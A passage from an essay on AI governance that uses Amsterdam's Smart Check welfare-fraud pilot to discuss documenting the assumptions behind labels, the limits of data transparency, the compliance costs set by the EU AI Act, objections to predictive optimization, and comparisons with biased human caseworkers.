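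The Smart Check pilot can't show whether documentation makes people better off. After it ended, applicants went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Evidence from elsewhere is also scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are comparatively rare. A Dutch court ruled SyRI, a national fraud detection system, unlawful in 2020, and researchers in Germany studied employment models that nobody had deployed. To learn whether documentation improves outcomes, researchers would need to follow people through similar systems with and without it.

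### Disclosure without access

A developer can write a detailed, plausible account of its data that is false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of data from access to the data. Someone who wants to check that a dataset is representative needs a large random sample or the whole set, but the transparency rules examined in the paper often require only descriptions.

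They compare AI disclosure to food labels, which its advocates often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Regulators may find it even harder to police claims about where training data came from than claims about vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure.

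Access to the data wouldn't settle what they measure either. An inspector who had every personnel file at the care company would still have to ask the homes why people left. That is easier with a written record of which assumption to check and who made the original entries.

As the objection says, nobody should accept a record on trust, but privacy law need not prevent checks. Amsterdam could not legally hand over applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, and officials ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as a first, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows. The arrangement still required trust, since the city could have altered the totals, and officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. It also depended on the city's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports had earlier spent two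 years trying to get the training data, model and code behind another European city's welfare decisions.

Regulators are in a stronger position than journalists because Article 74(12) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, entitles market surveillance authorities to full access, including remote access, to the datasets used to develop a high-risk system where they need it for their work. They may not have enough staff to use that right.

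### The cost to developers

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo thinks the 2026 amendments mostly bought time and were otherwise "more cosmetic than real".

Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and ended up without a usable system. A company with 40 care homes could not afford that. Wang and colleagues also found that practitioners at larger companies were more involved in data compliance. Small developers might respond to heavy duties by leaving the market or by copying someone else's template. A copied assumption is worse than none because it looks as if somebody has checked it.

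But stating an assumption takes much less work than proving it. The care company could complete the first five fields of its record with a few conversations and some calls to payroll. If two supervisors each spent half an hour on each of 200 files to test the assumptions, the audit would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. The company can avoid the audit by claiming less, for example by using its forecasts only to plan recruitment. A developer that wants to reject people based on a claim about their character has less reason to complain about the work needed to support it.

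This answers the objection only for point (d). Raposo objects to the combined burden of the duties on high-risk systems, which could be excessive even if this duty is reasonable.

### Predictions that nobody should make

Some critics think that better documentation distracts from whether an organisation should make a prediction at all. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the most developed version of this argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They identify seven recurring flaws in systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future outcomes, such as tools for bail, child welfare and hiring.

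An assumption record addresses two of the flaws, a mismatch between the label and what decision-makers care about and a difference between the training data and the people the system will judge. But even a perfect label would not remove the others. Some social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, an accurate forecast may not show which action would help, and people need a way to contest decisions, which reduces the promised savings. The researchers conclude that developers should have to justify using such systems at all.

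De Zwart raised a related objection to Smart Check, questioning whether a city may legitimately use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International opposes this practice in social services, while the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, calls it a difficult question and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

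The objection that the future is unpredictable applies more strongly to the care company than to Smart Check. The care company would be judging applicants on events up to a year away, while an application already contains an error or doesn't when Smart Check scores it, and an investigator can often check. In both cases, evidence that a label is valid can't show that the use is justified. An organisation should decide openly whether the use is justified before it spends money on data. Amsterdam's city councillors first heard about Smart Check after years of development, in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

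A model's purpose can also change how much a weak label matters. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. That model would also need measurement assumptions, but a wrong prediction might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

### The comparison with existing practice

If an organisation rejects every imperfect label, people will keep making the decisions, and their judgement is also flawed. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a model's rankings could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people. Their main measure in New York was missed court dates, so "crime" describes the label loosely. The estimate still suggests that a model with an imperfect label can improve on judges' decisions.

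Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Amsterdam's Smart Check, made a similar argument when he pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

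Comparing the model with existing practice is right, and it makes good measurement more important. If investigators are harsher on some groups, a caseworker who resists that prejudice will look careless, so the organisation needs a standard independent of both the model and the usual process. People can also explain their reasons and respond to facts that no form records, although Amsterdam's caseworkers may not often have had time.

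The city could have divided new applications at random between the model and the caseworkers. Investigators would then have checked the flagged applications from both groups, along with a random sample of unflagged ones. They wouldn't have known which applications had been flagged or by which method, and the city would have removed names and nationalities where possible. The results would have shown how many people each method flagged wrongly and how many errors it missed. Since this would have meant checking applications nobody had found suspicious, the city would have needed to limit the checks to documents it already held and promise that the results wouldn't affect anyone's benefits.
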